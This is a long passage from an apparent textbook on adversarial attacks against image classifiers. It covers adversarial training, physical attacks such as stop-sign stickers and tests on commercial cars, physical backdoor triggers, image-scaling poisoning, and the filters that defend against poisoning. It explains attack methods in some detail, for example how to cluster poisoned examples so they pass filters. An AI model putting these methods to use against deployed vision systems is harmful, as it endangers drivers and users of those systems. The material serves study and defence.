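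*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images for each, the gap was 17.47 points. Bunzel could not find a published figure for the exact architecture of more than half of the CIFAR-10 models, and used the figure for a related architecture instead. Leaving out models with substituted figures changes the CIFAR-10 gap to 7.92 points and the CIFAR-100 gap to 13.96. The ImageNet figure needed no substitutes and is the most reliable of the three.

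The second drawback is computation. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. PGD with ten moves adds ten more such pairs, so the 15,600 steps of the CIFAR-10 example would take as much work as about 172,000 ordinary ones. One-step training only doubles the work. For models at the top of the leaderboard, dataset size adds even more computation than this elevenfold increase. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, put the largest CIFAR-10 run at 500 million training samples and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also cite a scaling study that casts doubt on whether more computation alone can bring current methods up to human robustness.

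Habibi and colleagues propose a network of coupled oscillators that needs no adversarial examples in training. They report a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8, which is higher than the results in the table but not comparable with them. The network starts from random internal states, so they tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws, and RobustBench does not accept models with a random element. The network also has lower clean accuracy than the large adversarially trained networks.

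### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training takes much less compute than PGD training, and in the table it comes close to the PGD-trained model of 2018 with a smaller network. But it can fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, sometimes within one, robust accuracy against PGD falls to nearly zero, while accuracy against FGSM rises, at times above the accuracy on clean images. A trainer who checks the model only against FGSM would mistake this failure for improvement.

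Teymourian and colleagues attribute the failure to FGSM's fixed step length. With a bound of 8, FGSM tests the model only at changes of 8 levels. The model can therefore lower its training loss by becoming accurate near those points, while the loss rises sharply at smaller changes. When they tested a collapsed model, one-step changes of 2 levels defeated it far more often than changes of 6 levels in the same direction. Smaller changes should be easier to resist, so the model had adapted to the step length rather than become robust.

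An FGSM accuracy above the clean accuracy also suggests that the altered images are easier to classify than the originals, and many of them do have a lower loss. The trainer's attack then produces something like unlearnable examples, because the perturbation helps the network predict the label.

Larger bounds make the collapse more likely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100 at four bounds, including N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise before its single step to prevent the collapse. N-FGSM was at most 1.1 points behind PGD training at the three smaller bounds, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% at the largest. PGD training did not collapse there, but its robust accuracy was only 4.13%.

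Early warning of the collapse is useful because most one-step methods cannot recover from it. Teymourian and colleagues measure the cosine between the loss gradients with respect to the pixels before and after the adversarial step. If the loss is nearly linear between those two points, the gradients point in nearly the same direction and the cosine is close to 1. The cosine drops as the loss becomes less linear. In one FGSM run, it started to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The measurement adds very little computation because training already computes almost all of both gradients.

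Their training method, SORA, uses similar information to set the length of the next step:

1. It starts from a random point within the bound and computes the gradient g with respect to the pixels.
2. For each pixel value, it draws a random step length between 0 and a current maximum α*, and moves the value by that amount in the direction of the sign of g.
3. It computes the gradient g′ at the new point while updating the weights.
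4. It updates a running average v of sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries of g. This ratio is 1 if the gradient has not changed.
5. It sets α* to α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed limit, where α₀ is a base step size.

If v is 0.9, the maximum step is ten times α₀, and if v drops to 0.5, it is only twice α₀. Training therefore takes long steps where the loss is close to linear and short ones where it curves, and because the lengths are random, the network can't adapt to a fixed distance. Teymourian and colleagues report that this consistently prevented the collapse on all the datasets and architectures they tried, with the same settings throughout. This matters for a fast method because searching for new settings on every dataset would use up the time it saves.

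*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) keeps the weak one-step attack but replaces the adversarial loss with an upper bound on that loss, which also penalises large changes in the network's outputs between the clean and altered images. The bound overestimates the loss, and its gradients can be too large late in training, so one version of the method gradually returns to the ordinary adversarial loss.

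### Robust to which attacks?

Critics of adversarial training have long argued that a model learns to resist the attack it was trained on rather than attacks in general. In 2018, Kurakin and colleagues divided this criticism into three objections and gave the replies available at the time. The first objection is that the model overfits to a particular attack algorithm, and the FGSM collapse is an extreme case. By then, adding noise before the attack begins had overcome this problem on small datasets. The objection is now much weaker for PGD training, because PGD-trained models keep most of their robustness against AutoAttack, which includes methods not used in their training.

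The next objection is that many forms of adversarial training unintentionally cause gradient masking. The model's gradients become useless to an attacker who follows them, for example because they are zero almost everywhere or point away from the decision boundary. A defence can have this effect without moving the boundary, so the adversarial examples still exist but the usual way of finding them fails. One remedy is to train on adversarial examples computed against several other models, whose gradients training the network cannot distort.

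Gradient masking can make robust accuracy unreliable when it is measured with a single white-box attack. An attacker can get around the masking by computing adversarial examples on a surrogate model or by using a search that needs no gradients. If such an attack does better than the white-box one, the gradients were misleading, since full knowledge of the model should never make an attacker weaker. Croce and colleagues require models to have gradients that are generally not zero, to contain no randomness, and to run no optimisation while classifying. These requirements exclude most defences that make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness.

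Some inflated figures have appeared despite the rules. One model with an added step that suppresses small variations in its features had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record. An attack adapted to that step reduced this to 73.10%, although Bunzel still ranks the model first on the older figure. The figure for a network based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% after correction. Small differences near the top of the leaderboard therefore mean little, because these corrections are large compared with the gaps between neighbouring entries. But the corrections are small compared with the gap between defended and undefended models, so gradient masking can't explain most of what adversarial training achieves.

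Durgule trained models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using two different perturbation bounds. The models had quite different robust accuracies, but their average loss during a PGD attack and the agreement between their successive gradients were much the same. A sudden loss of gradient agreement may warn of a collapse, as Teymourian and colleagues found, but a trainer can't judge how robust a model is from steady agreement. The experiments used a single small architecture, so they show only that such measurements can mislead.

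Kurakin and colleagues considered one objection unanswered, which is that the model becomes robust only within the kind of region used in training. A model trained against changes of up to 8 levels anywhere in the picture may still fail if the attacker makes large changes to the background alone. Croce and colleagues give an example without an attacker. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog changes nearly all the pixels by far more than 8 levels, in a smooth pattern that the training attack never produces. However, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

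There is also evidence that robustness carries over to other bounds. The large models in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* were trained against changes limited separately for each pixel value. Against attacks that instead limited the total size of the change, measured in two different ways, they improved on the previous best models of this type by about 14 and 13 points. The objection is right that the training bound limits what a trainer can promise, but training can also improve robustness to attacks outside that bound.

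### Whether it also helps against poisoning

A trainer might hope that adversarial training also protects against altered training data. For one kind of poison there is a simple argument that it should. Suppose a poisoner has changed a clean image x into x̃, with no value moved by more than ε, and has left the correct label y in place. The trainer has only x̃, but x is one of the images within ε of it. Therefore

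max over δ of ℓ(x̃ + δ, y; θ) ≥ ℓ(x, y; θ).

The worst-case loss around the poisoned image is at least as large as the ordinary loss on the clean one. If adversarial training makes the worst-case loss small, the loss on the clean image must be small too, so the model has learned to classify clean images it never saw. This argument applies directly to unlearnable examples.

This argument holds only if the trainer's bound is at least as large as the poisoner's. The poisoner in the opening threat model may change values by 16 levels, twice the usual bound for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Training must also make the worst-case loss small, which it often doesn't, as the robust accuracies in the table suggest. Finally, PGD only estimates the worst case. If it misses the true maximum, a low training loss no longer guarantees a low loss on the clean image.

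The inequality offers much less protection against a targeted attack, because it concerns the training images and the attacker wants a different image misclassified. In the two-number model, the poisoned weights classify both original training images correctly but misclassify the target. Adversarial training may still disrupt a poison computed for an ordinary network, since it changes the path the weights take during training. But a white-box poisoner knows about any adversarial steps and can train the surrogates in the same way.

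The argument fails for backdoors with wrong labels. A white square stamped on a dark corner changes some values by more than 200 levels, so the clean image is far outside the region that the trainer searches. Within that region, the trainer teaches the network the attacker's label, because that is the label in the file. Adversarial training could even make a backdoor easier to learn, because it discourages the network from relying on faint features that a change of 8 levels can erase, and a bold trigger would survive such a change.

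On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more, on average, than the best small-budget availability attack before Engstrom and colleagues'. A trainer who adopted it only to prevent such an attack would therefore lose more accuracy than the attack could remove. Engstrom and colleagues' attack does more damage, but the inequality covers it only if the poisoner makes small changes and keeps the labels correct.

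## Digital and physical attacks

In their chapter on the 2017 contest, Kurakin and colleagues call an attack digital if the attacker has direct access to the model's input data and can choose the exact numbers it receives. The poisoners described so far and a trainer who runs PGD both set exact pixel values, so their attacks are digital. In a physical attack, the model gets its input from a sensor such as a camera, and the attacker can only place objects where the sensor will record them. The attacker has less precise control over the resulting numbers because they depend on the camera angle, the distance and the light.

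In *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction based on timing. A digital attacker changes the image after the camera has formed it, while a physical attacker changes the scene beforehand. They therefore also count shining light onto an object as a physical attack.

Researchers usually set different limits for digital and physical attackers. In *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), for example, the digital attacker may change the whole image within a small bound, while the physical attacker may put any values into a patch that covers about 5% of the pixels.

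Digital attackers also differ in how precisely they can set pixel values. Networks usually work with decimal numbers, but ordinary image files store only whole ones. An attacker with access to the array in memory can set a value to 100.3, while someone who uploads a file must choose 100 or 101. Kurakin and colleagues mention that rounding to 8 bits per value sometimes defeated an early attack that searched for the smallest possible change to an image.

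### From the object to the pixel

When an attacker prints an altered image and someone else photographs the print, the printer shifts the colours, the camera captures the page at a slight angle, the lens blurs it, the sensor adds noise and the software compresses the result. These distortions can erase small changes to single pixels, which often depend on contrasts between neighbours. If the attacker has raised one value by 8 levels and lowered the next by 8, a blur that averages the two removes the change, but raising a whole region by 8 levels would survive the same blur.

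Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measured several of these effects separately on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a bound of 16 levels. For each transformation, they calculated a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again afterward. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the images from FGSM and from the basic iterative method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression had higher destruction rates, up to 80–90% for iterative attacks, but no transformation destroyed every adversarial image.

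### Printed photographs

In the main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues sent images through a real printer and camera:

1. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool an Inception-v3 network whose weights they knew.
2. They printed clean and altered versions together on an office printer, with QR codes in the corners of each page.
3. They photographed the pages by hand with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight in front.
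4. Software used the codes to straighten the photographs and cut out each picture.
5. The network classified the original files and the photographs.

They compared FGSM, the basic iterative method, and a variant of the latter that steers each image towards the class the network considers least likely. Each row of the table shows the network's accuracy on 102 randomly chosen images, so low accuracy on altered images means the attack succeeded.

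| Attack | ε | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 70.7% | 71.7% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 71.6% | 82.1% |

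The least-likely-class method was the most effective attack on image files but the least effective on photographs of printed images. With a bound of 16, it reduced the network's accuracy to 1% on the files but only to 60% on the photographs, compared with 71.1% on photographs of clean prints. With a bound of 2, the camera removed nearly all of the attack's effect, leaving a difference of 3 points between altered and clean prints. FGSM, a cruder method, lost almost none of its effect at the larger bound. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which the camera is more likely to destroy.

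In another test, the attacker used only images where the digital attack worked and the network was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. For FGSM with a bound of 16, this selection lowered the destruction rate to 5.1%. For the iterative methods, it often raised the rate, for example from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic method at the same bound. High confidence on the digital image therefore does not reliably predict whether an iterative attack will survive printing, probably because the attack gained that confidence by exploiting exact pixel values.

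The conditions were mild, as the pages were not photographed in rain or from a moving car. However, the attacks were not designed to account for the camera, so an attacker who plans for it should do better.

### Optimising over many simulated views

An attacker can plan for the camera by simulating it. Let v stand for one possible view, meaning one combination of angle, distance, light, blur and so on, and let v(x) be the array that the model receives when it sees x that way. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

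minimise over δ the average over v of ℓ(v(x* + δ), y*; θ).

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains this technique, called expectation over transformations, as a way to beat defences that randomly transform an image before classifying it. It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attacker can therefore sample several random transformations, compute the gradient through each, average the gradients and take a step, then repeat with new transformations. Some operations, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. The attacker can apply such an operation as usual when computing the loss, but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient.

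The two-number model shows why the result is usually a larger change. With the weights (−0.9, 0.5), the altered image (1.1, 1.9) scored −0.04, just low enough for the wrong label. Suppose the lighting adds an amount c, between −0.2 and 0.2, to both numbers. The score becomes −0.04 − 0.4c, which is positive when c is below −0.1, so the attack fails in the darkest quarter of the range. If the attacker changes the image to (1.2, 1.8), the score is at most −0.10 and the attack works across the whole range. The clean image (1, 2) keeps its correct label in all of these lighting conditions.

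The method covers only variation that the attacker has simulated, and it gets harder as that variation grows. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a defence that applies a sequence of transformations chosen at random from a set of 25. Attacks that averaged over 10 or 40 samples could not reduce its accuracy to zero.

### Stickers on stop signs and tests on commercial cars

Because cameras lose small changes, most physical attacks use changes that people can see but do not find suspicious. The best-known example is an attack on stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018. According to Fang and colleagues, the attacker first computes a perturbation with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, to find where changes matter most. The attacker then optimises the pattern within those areas and attaches black and white stickers there by hand, which look like vandalism to a driver.

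A classifier can fail on cropped pictures of signs without a car missing a sign on the road. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The attackers generated perturbations for speed-limit signs without access to the car's software, made them robust with random image transformations, and printed the signs at full size. According to the paper, the signs consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions.

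*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) presents the first large-scale measurement of physical adversarial attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition systems. Some published attacks succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions of certain systems, but they did not generalise to others. Overall success rates were much lower than academic results had suggested.

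One probable reason is a common design feature called spatial memorization, which means the system remembers a sign once it has recognised it at a certain place. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must then prevent recognition for the whole approach. If a sticker hides the sign in 95% of frames and the car records 60 frames, the chance that the sign stays hidden in all of them is only about 5%, assuming independent frames. Real frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be higher, but the success rate per image still overstates the danger. Memory could instead help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false recognition may be enough.

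### Training on simulated stickers

Adversarial training against small changes offers little protection from stickers. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested it against the stop-sign stickers and against patterned eyeglass frames designed to fool face recognition. They also tested randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer.

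The face network distinguished ten people, and the frames covered 6.5% of each picture. The most robust adversarially trained network classified fewer than 40% of the faces correctly under strong attacks, and its accuracy on clean faces was below 70%. Randomized smoothing had an accuracy below 20% under attack. On 40 pictures of stop signs, the best adversarially trained network scored under 50% against stronger attacks, and randomized smoothing scored slightly above 60%.

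Wu and colleagues considered two explanations, that the networks had failed to learn robustness to small changes or that they had learned it but it was the wrong kind of robustness. Their tests support the second explanation. Against a 20-step PGD attack with a bound of 8 levels, an undefended face network scored 0%, while one of the adversarially trained networks scored 73.62%.

On a 32 × 32 pixel image, a 7 × 7 pixel sticker covers 147 of the 3,072 color values and can change each by up to 255 levels. A perturbation with a bound of 8 can change all 3,072 values, but each by at most 8 levels. Measured in straight-line distance, the sticker can move the image about seven times as far, which is outside the range the trainer searches.

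Wu and colleagues therefore kept adversarial training but replaced the attack:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the training image and find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Fix the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it, with a very large bound.
3. Train the network on the result with the correct label.

Trying every position is slow, so a faster version tries only a few positions where the gradient is largest. Networks trained with the full search classified over 90% of the attacked stop signs correctly, and those trained with the faster version about 85%. They recognised every clean stop sign and about 95% of clean traffic signs overall. The training also helped against the eyeglass frames, which aren't rectangular, and against patches covering 20% of a face image.

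All these tests simulated the attacks digitally. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes their results a lower bound on robustness, since a real sticker must also work from several viewpoints. This is a good argument for the stickers and frames they tested, but it doesn't cover other physical attacks, such as projected light. With only 40 stop signs, each picture accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the result.

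A defender against physical attacks can sometimes change the object as well as the model. In *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks*, the defender may alter the official sign designs to make the signs harder to attack.

### Physical objects as backdoor triggers

The sticker attacks don't alter training, but a backdoor can combine a digital step during training with a physical one at deployment, as *BadNets* showed with a Post-it note. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) studied physical triggers more systematically, using face recognition.

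They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven ordinary objects, taking 3,205 pictures indoors and outdoors. Their attacker could add mislabeled photographs to the training data but did not control training or know the weights or architecture. The victim retrained the last two layers of a network already trained on faces. When an object appeared in a quarter of the training images, the networks gave the attacker's label to the following shares of new photographs showing that object. The last column is for a weaker attacker, who supplied pictures of only ten of the 75 people in the training set and poisoned a quarter of those pictures.

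| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | VGG16, weaker attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 85% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 68% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | not tested |

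A poison budget of 25% is 50 times the 0.5% that was enough for the digital patches on CIFAR-10, but the training sets were much smaller. They contained about 428 clean photographs, so a quarter of the total is about 143 poisoned ones, fewer than the 250 on CIFAR-10. The experiments don't show whether 143 poisoned images would be enough in a training set of 50,000. In a small test on everyday objects with a smiley sticker as the trigger, the success rate passed 90% once 10% of the images were poisoned.

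The earrings failed because of their position. When Wenger and colleagues edited them onto the middle of the face, their success rate rose from 69% to 99%, while moving the sunglasses off the face lowered the sunglasses' success rate to 81%. Maps of the networks' responses showed that they depend mostly on the face. This qualifies the earlier argument that a pattern in an otherwise empty corner is easy to learn. If the victim keeps most layers of a face network frozen, and those layers largely ignore the edge of the picture, little information about a trigger there reaches the last layers.

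Physical triggers survive being photographed much better than faint perturbations do. When Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them and added noise, the triggers, especially the larger objects, kept working even where the network's accuracy on ordinary faces dropped noticeably.

A digital poisoner does not need photographs of people wearing the trigger object. Wenger and colleagues used image-editing software to paste sunglasses and bandanas into clean photographs, then trained networks on the edited pictures. People wearing real sunglasses or bandanas activated the backdoors about as well as digitally edited pictures did. An attacker can therefore work entirely with digital files during training and still use a physical object at deployment. Most earlier backdoor research had assumed that the attacker would have to edit the model's input while it was running, which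 this attack does not require.

Wenger and colleagues tested four defences that had been evaluated only on digital triggers, and none reliably detected physical ones. One defence flags training images that activate unusual groups of neurons. But photographs with real objects as triggers activated much the same neurons as clean photographs, presumably because the network had already learned the visual features of such objects.

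### Files that change when the trainer resizes them

Most image files are larger than the input a network expects, so training software shrinks them first. An attacker can exploit this by making a file that looks harmless at full size but shows something else once shrunk. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) uses this method to hide the poisoning in training images.

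Let S be the harmless picture at full size, and T the small picture that the attacker wants the network to receive. The attacker looks for a change Δ that solves

minimise ‖Δ‖², with no value of scale(S + Δ) more than τ away from T,

where scale is the victim's shrinking function and τ is a small tolerance, 1 level in their tests. A solution exists because common shrinking methods ignore most of the file. When bilinear scaling, in its basic form, reduces 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32, each new pixel stands for 64 old ones, but the software computes it from at most four of them. The attacker has to change only those few and can leave the rest alone.

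An attacker using an image-scaling attack has to know the scaling method and the network's input size, but not its weights or architecture. The scaling method and input size are part of the training procedure M, but most lists of what a white-box attacker knows omit them.

Quiring and Rieck enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and tested two attacks. The first used a black square as the trigger and gave the poisoned images a wrong label. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the backdoor worked almost perfectly, and hiding the square with the scaling trick did not reduce its success. At full size, the hidden square left some odd noise that a person might overlook in a quick check. The second attack blended the target into correctly labelled images at 30% opacity, as Shafahi and colleagues had done. The scaling trick made the blended target invisible at full size and reduced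 the success rate only slightly.

A trainer can look for this manipulation by shrinking a file, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. Comparing brightness histograms detected 94.5% of the blended images and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. This method could not reliably detect the hidden squares, which change too little of the picture. It also did much worse on blended images that the attacker had adjusted to make the histograms match. A simpler precaution is to inspect the shrunken images, since the network can learn only from those.

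Scaling attacks also complicate the perturbation bound in the opening threat model, which assumes that the human checker and the network are given the same array. The file may contain a few heavily changed pixels that nobody notices, while the resized image contains a clearly visible black square. A threat model therefore needs to specify whether its bound applies to the file or to the resized image.

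### Whether a digital attacker would bother

Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that digital attacks on trained models are a real problem. They argue that an attacker who changes the pixels after the camera has recorded them must already have broken into the system. Ordinary information security should prevent that, and an attacker with that access could change the prediction directly. If the attacker instead sends altered images to a public service, the only result is that the attacker gets a wrong answer. They recommend studying physical attacks instead.

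The argument is convincing for a camera wired to a computer in a car, but weaker for any service that accepts files from the public. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of a spammer who uploads a doctored PNG to get past a social network's filter. The spammer legitimately controls every value in the file, has no access to the filter's output, and wants the wrong answer that Mucsányi and colleagues consider worthless.

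The objection that an attacker who can set exact pixel values could simply change the prediction is much weaker at training time. Someone whose pictures end up in another party's training set controls their exact pixel values without breaking into any system. The model doesn't exist yet, so there is no prediction to change, and the attacker may have no access to the model once it is trained. The objection still applies to an insider who can also change the finished model, but not to the insider Quiring and Rieck consider, who can alter the data but not the training process or the model.

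An attacker who uploads a file may still lack exact control over the training image, because the website or the trainer may crop, shrink or compress it. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, compression destroyed many of the iterative adversarial examples. Those examples attacked a finished model, so the results may not apply to poisoned training images. The attacker can also include known processing in the optimisation, and can sometimes download the uploaded image to check the result.

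An attack is harder to classify as digital or physical when a photographed object enters the training set. If the attacker puts on a bandana, takes a picture and uploads it with a wrong label, the trigger is physical, but the attacker still controls the file and could edit it. If tourists happen to photograph the attacker in the bandana and upload the pictures themselves, the poisoning is physical because the attacker has changed only the scene. This attacker is much weaker because they cannot choose the labels, and triggers on correctly labelled images hardly work without additional changes to the pixels. They also cannot use gradient matching, which depends on making small changes to the pixel values in a file.

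The table sorts the main cases by what the attacker controls at each stage.

| In training | At deployment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pixel values | A doctored PNG sent to a spam filter |
| Nothing | Objects in the scene | Stickers on a stop sign |
| Pixel values | Nothing | Gradient matching against one target image |
| Pixel values | Pixel values | A bright pixel added to digits in *BadNets* |
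| Pixel values | Objects in the scene | Pasted sunglasses in training, real ones later (Wenger and colleagues) |
| Objects in the scene | Objects in the scene | A bandana that other people photograph and upload |

In the third row, the target image must still reach the model in a form the poison was made for. If a camera records the target, as in the luggage example, the attacker could compute the gradient g* as an average over many simulated views of the bag, all labeled "safe". Geiping and colleagues' CIFAR-10 success rates don't indicate how well that would work.

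## Defences against a white-box poisoner

A white-box poisoner knows the training procedure M, including any defence the trainer uses. If the trainer runs a filter F over the dataset before training, the finished weights are M(F(D̃), s). To test the filter against an attacker who knows it, the tester must search for the dataset D̃ that does the most harm after filtering. Reusing poison computed for an unfiltered victim only shows whether the filter stops attackers who don't expect it.

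A defence that stops existing attacks can still fail against attacks designed to evade it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) ran existing attacks against five filters, and none of the attacks got through. They then designed three new attacks to evade the filters, and all three got past all five.

### Filtering out unusual examples

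Filtering relies on a simple argument. Poison that looks like clean data should hardly change the model, so an attacker has to use examples that look different, and the trainer can discard those. The five filters measure "different" in different ways:

- **L2:** the example's distance from the average of its class.
- **Slab:** the same distance, measured only along the line that joins the two class averages.
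- **Loss:** how badly a model trained on the whole dataset fits the example.
- **SVD:** how far the example lies outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data.
- **k-NN:** the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour.

In the tests, the attacker may add examples equal to 3% of the clean data, and the filter discards the most unusual 5% of each class. The attacker wants to raise the overall error and knows the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set.

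Each filter compares an example with a dataset that already contains the poison, and the attacker can exploit this by putting the poisoned examples close together. In a tight cluster of six, every example has five near neighbours, so the k-NN filter keeps them all. Clustering also helps against the SVD and loss filters, because fitting a whole group reduces a model's total error more than fitting one stray example does. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering barely limits the attacker when the victim is a two-class linear classifier of a common type. If the filter's limits are fixed and suitably shaped, copies of two distinct examples, one per class, can produce any weights that a more varied set of the same size could. The attacker can add a little noise to each copy in case the trainer discards duplicates.

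Clustering poisoned examples does little to weaken the L2 and slab filters, because a few examples barely move a class average. But this stability also makes the filters predictable. Suppose a class has 1,000 clean examples and the filter removes anything more than 10 units from the average. Thirty poisoned examples placed 9 units away in the same direction move the average by only 0.26 units. The attacker can therefore treat the filter's limits as fixed and look for the most harmful examples within them.

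In one of the attacks, the attacker picks "decoy" weights that have a high error on the test set but a low error on the training set, then looks for poisoned examples that make training end at those weights. The attacker can also require the poison to have a low loss under the decoy weights, so discarding examples with a high loss doesn't help.

With the filters in place, 3% poisoned data raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. No person looks at the data in these attacks, which is an advantage an image poisoner may lack. A poisoned "email" is only a list of word counts, and may not correspond to any sentence that someone could write.

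### Why gradient-matched images pass

Gradient matching gets past both human checkers and filters, even though it is not designed to evade filters. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4%, or 2,000 poisoned images in a class of 5,000. The filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned on average, compared with 200 expected by chance. The remaining 1,752 poisoned images still made up 3.5% of the training set, well above the 1% budget in most of their experiments. When the filter removed 1,000 images, it caught 467 poisoned ones, compared with 400 expected by chance.

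The filter does so badly against gradient matching because it relies on poisoned images having unusual features for their label. Feature collision gives them such features, but gradient matching doesn't need to. When Geiping and colleagues plotted the features, the poisoned images were about as far from their class average and from the target as clean images were.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) criticises common filters for assuming that poison lies far from clean data, since stronger attacks keep it close. Its method, EPIC, repeatedly drops images during training if their gradients are isolated from those of other images.

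### Cleaning from a few verified images

A trainer who already has some confirmed poison can search for more like it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an expert has verified 22 images from a CIFAR-10 training set: two clean ones from each class, and two poisoned ones. SAGE then works as follows:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, so that images of the same class get similar features. This network stays fixed from then on.
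2. Compute the similarity between each unverified training image and the 22 verified ones, as the cosine of the angle between their features.
3. Give every verified image a weight of exp(τ × similarity), where τ is a number learned in step 1.
4. Remove the unverified image if the two poisoned examples hold at least half of the total weight.

Suppose that τ is 13 and a picture of a frog has a similarity of 0.9 to the two poisoned frogs, 0.7 to the two clean frogs and 0.3 to the other 18 clean images. The poisoned examples then get 93% of the weight, so SAGE removes the picture. If the picture instead has a similarity of 0.7 to the poisoned frogs and 0.9 to the clean frogs, the poisoned examples get 7% of the weight and SAGE keeps it. SAGE doesn't fit any parameters to the 22 images, which are far too few to train a classifier on.

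Han and colleagues report that SAGE found, on average, at least 480 of 500 poisoned images for each of three single-target attacks (feature collision, bullseye and gradient matching). It removed less than 2% of the training set and kept each attack's success rate at or below 5%. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, which succeeded 90–94% of the time without a defence and 13–46% of the time with SAGE.

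With a bound of 16, gradient matching succeeded in 95% of cases against undefended networks, whose average accuracy was 94.9%. Deep k-NN, a rival filter, removed only 225 of the 50,000 images and left about 461 of the 500 poisoned ones in place, yet the success rate fell to 10% and accuracy to 90.1%. It is hard to see how removing so few images could have either effect. EPIC removed about 20,000 images but only 60 of the poisoned ones, fewer than the 200 or so that random deletion would have caught, yet the success rate fell to 5%. The defended networks may have differed from the undefended ones in some other way, in which case that difference may also explain part of SAGE's apparent success. The count of 480 poisoned images found doesn't depend on this.

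In these tests, the feature collision and bullseye attackers have the pretrained network that the victim will fine-tune, and the gradient matching attacker knows the architecture and training procedure. But none of the seven attacks is adapted to SAGE. Han and colleagues suggest how one could be, for example by penalising similarity to known poison while computing the images. They argue that this is difficult if the attacker can't see the feature network or predict which images the expert will verify, and they make no claim about an attacker who knows the verified set. An attacker with neither piece of information could instead make the poisoned images differ from one another, so that the two the expert finds are little help in identifying the rest. This might weaken the attack, and Han and colleagues leave testing it to future work.

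Finding the two poisoned examples could also take a lot of work. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with correct labels. If 1% of the training images were poisoned, annotators with that miss rate would have to inspect about 1,400 random images to find two.

### Limiting each image's influence

Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. It requires that changing one example has little effect on the outcome of training, which is also what a trainer wants when some examples are poisoned. Leaving out a small extra term that practical versions allow, the condition is

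Pr[M(D̃) has property A] ≤ eᶜ × Pr[M(D) has property A],

for any property A and any two datasets that differ in one example. The number c measures the strength of the privacy, and smaller is stronger. If the datasets differ in k examples, the factor becomes eᵏᶜ.

Let A be the event that the model labels the target dog as a frog, and suppose that this happens in 1% of training runs on clean data. With c = 0.1, ten altered images can raise the probability to at most 2.7%. With 47 altered images the limit passes 100%, so the formula guarantees no protection against the 500 images of the opening threat model. The probabilities are over the random noise in training, so the guarantee also requires that the attacker doesn't know the seed when choosing the images.

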